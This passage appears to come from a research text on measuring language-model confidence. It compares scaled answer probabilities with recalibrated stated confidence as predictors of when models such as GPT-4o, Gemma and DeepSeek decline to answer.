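With more than two options, the scaled probability of the best answer also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Suppose GPT-4o gives its best answer 97% on two four-option questions. On the first, the other three options share the remaining 3% equally, and on the second, one of them gets nearly all of it. With GPT-4o's scaling constant of 4.1, the first 97% becomes about 50% and the second about 61%. A fairer comparison would let the effect of raw probability follow a flexible curve and include the probabilities of the other options. If the raw probabilities then predicted equally well when the model declines to answer, the scaled probabilities' advantage would come from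 how the researchers summarized the raw ones.

Even so, the scaled number comes entirely from the model's own output except for one constant, and Schwarz's point that the scale for credences is conventional applies here too. If the scaled number predicts the model's choices better, we can reasonably treat it as a better measurement of whatever guides those choices, though the model may not represent that number anywhere.

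Recalibrating a model's stated confidence can make it a poorer guide to what the model will do. Kumaran and colleagues also corrected stated confidence, using a rule that mapped each rating to the accuracy of answers with that rating. The correction made the ratings better calibrated in all four models. It also increased how much they helped predict whether GPT-4o and Qwen would decline to answer, but it reduced their contribution from 0.064 to 0.019 in Gemma and from 0.043 to 0.011 in DeepSeek.
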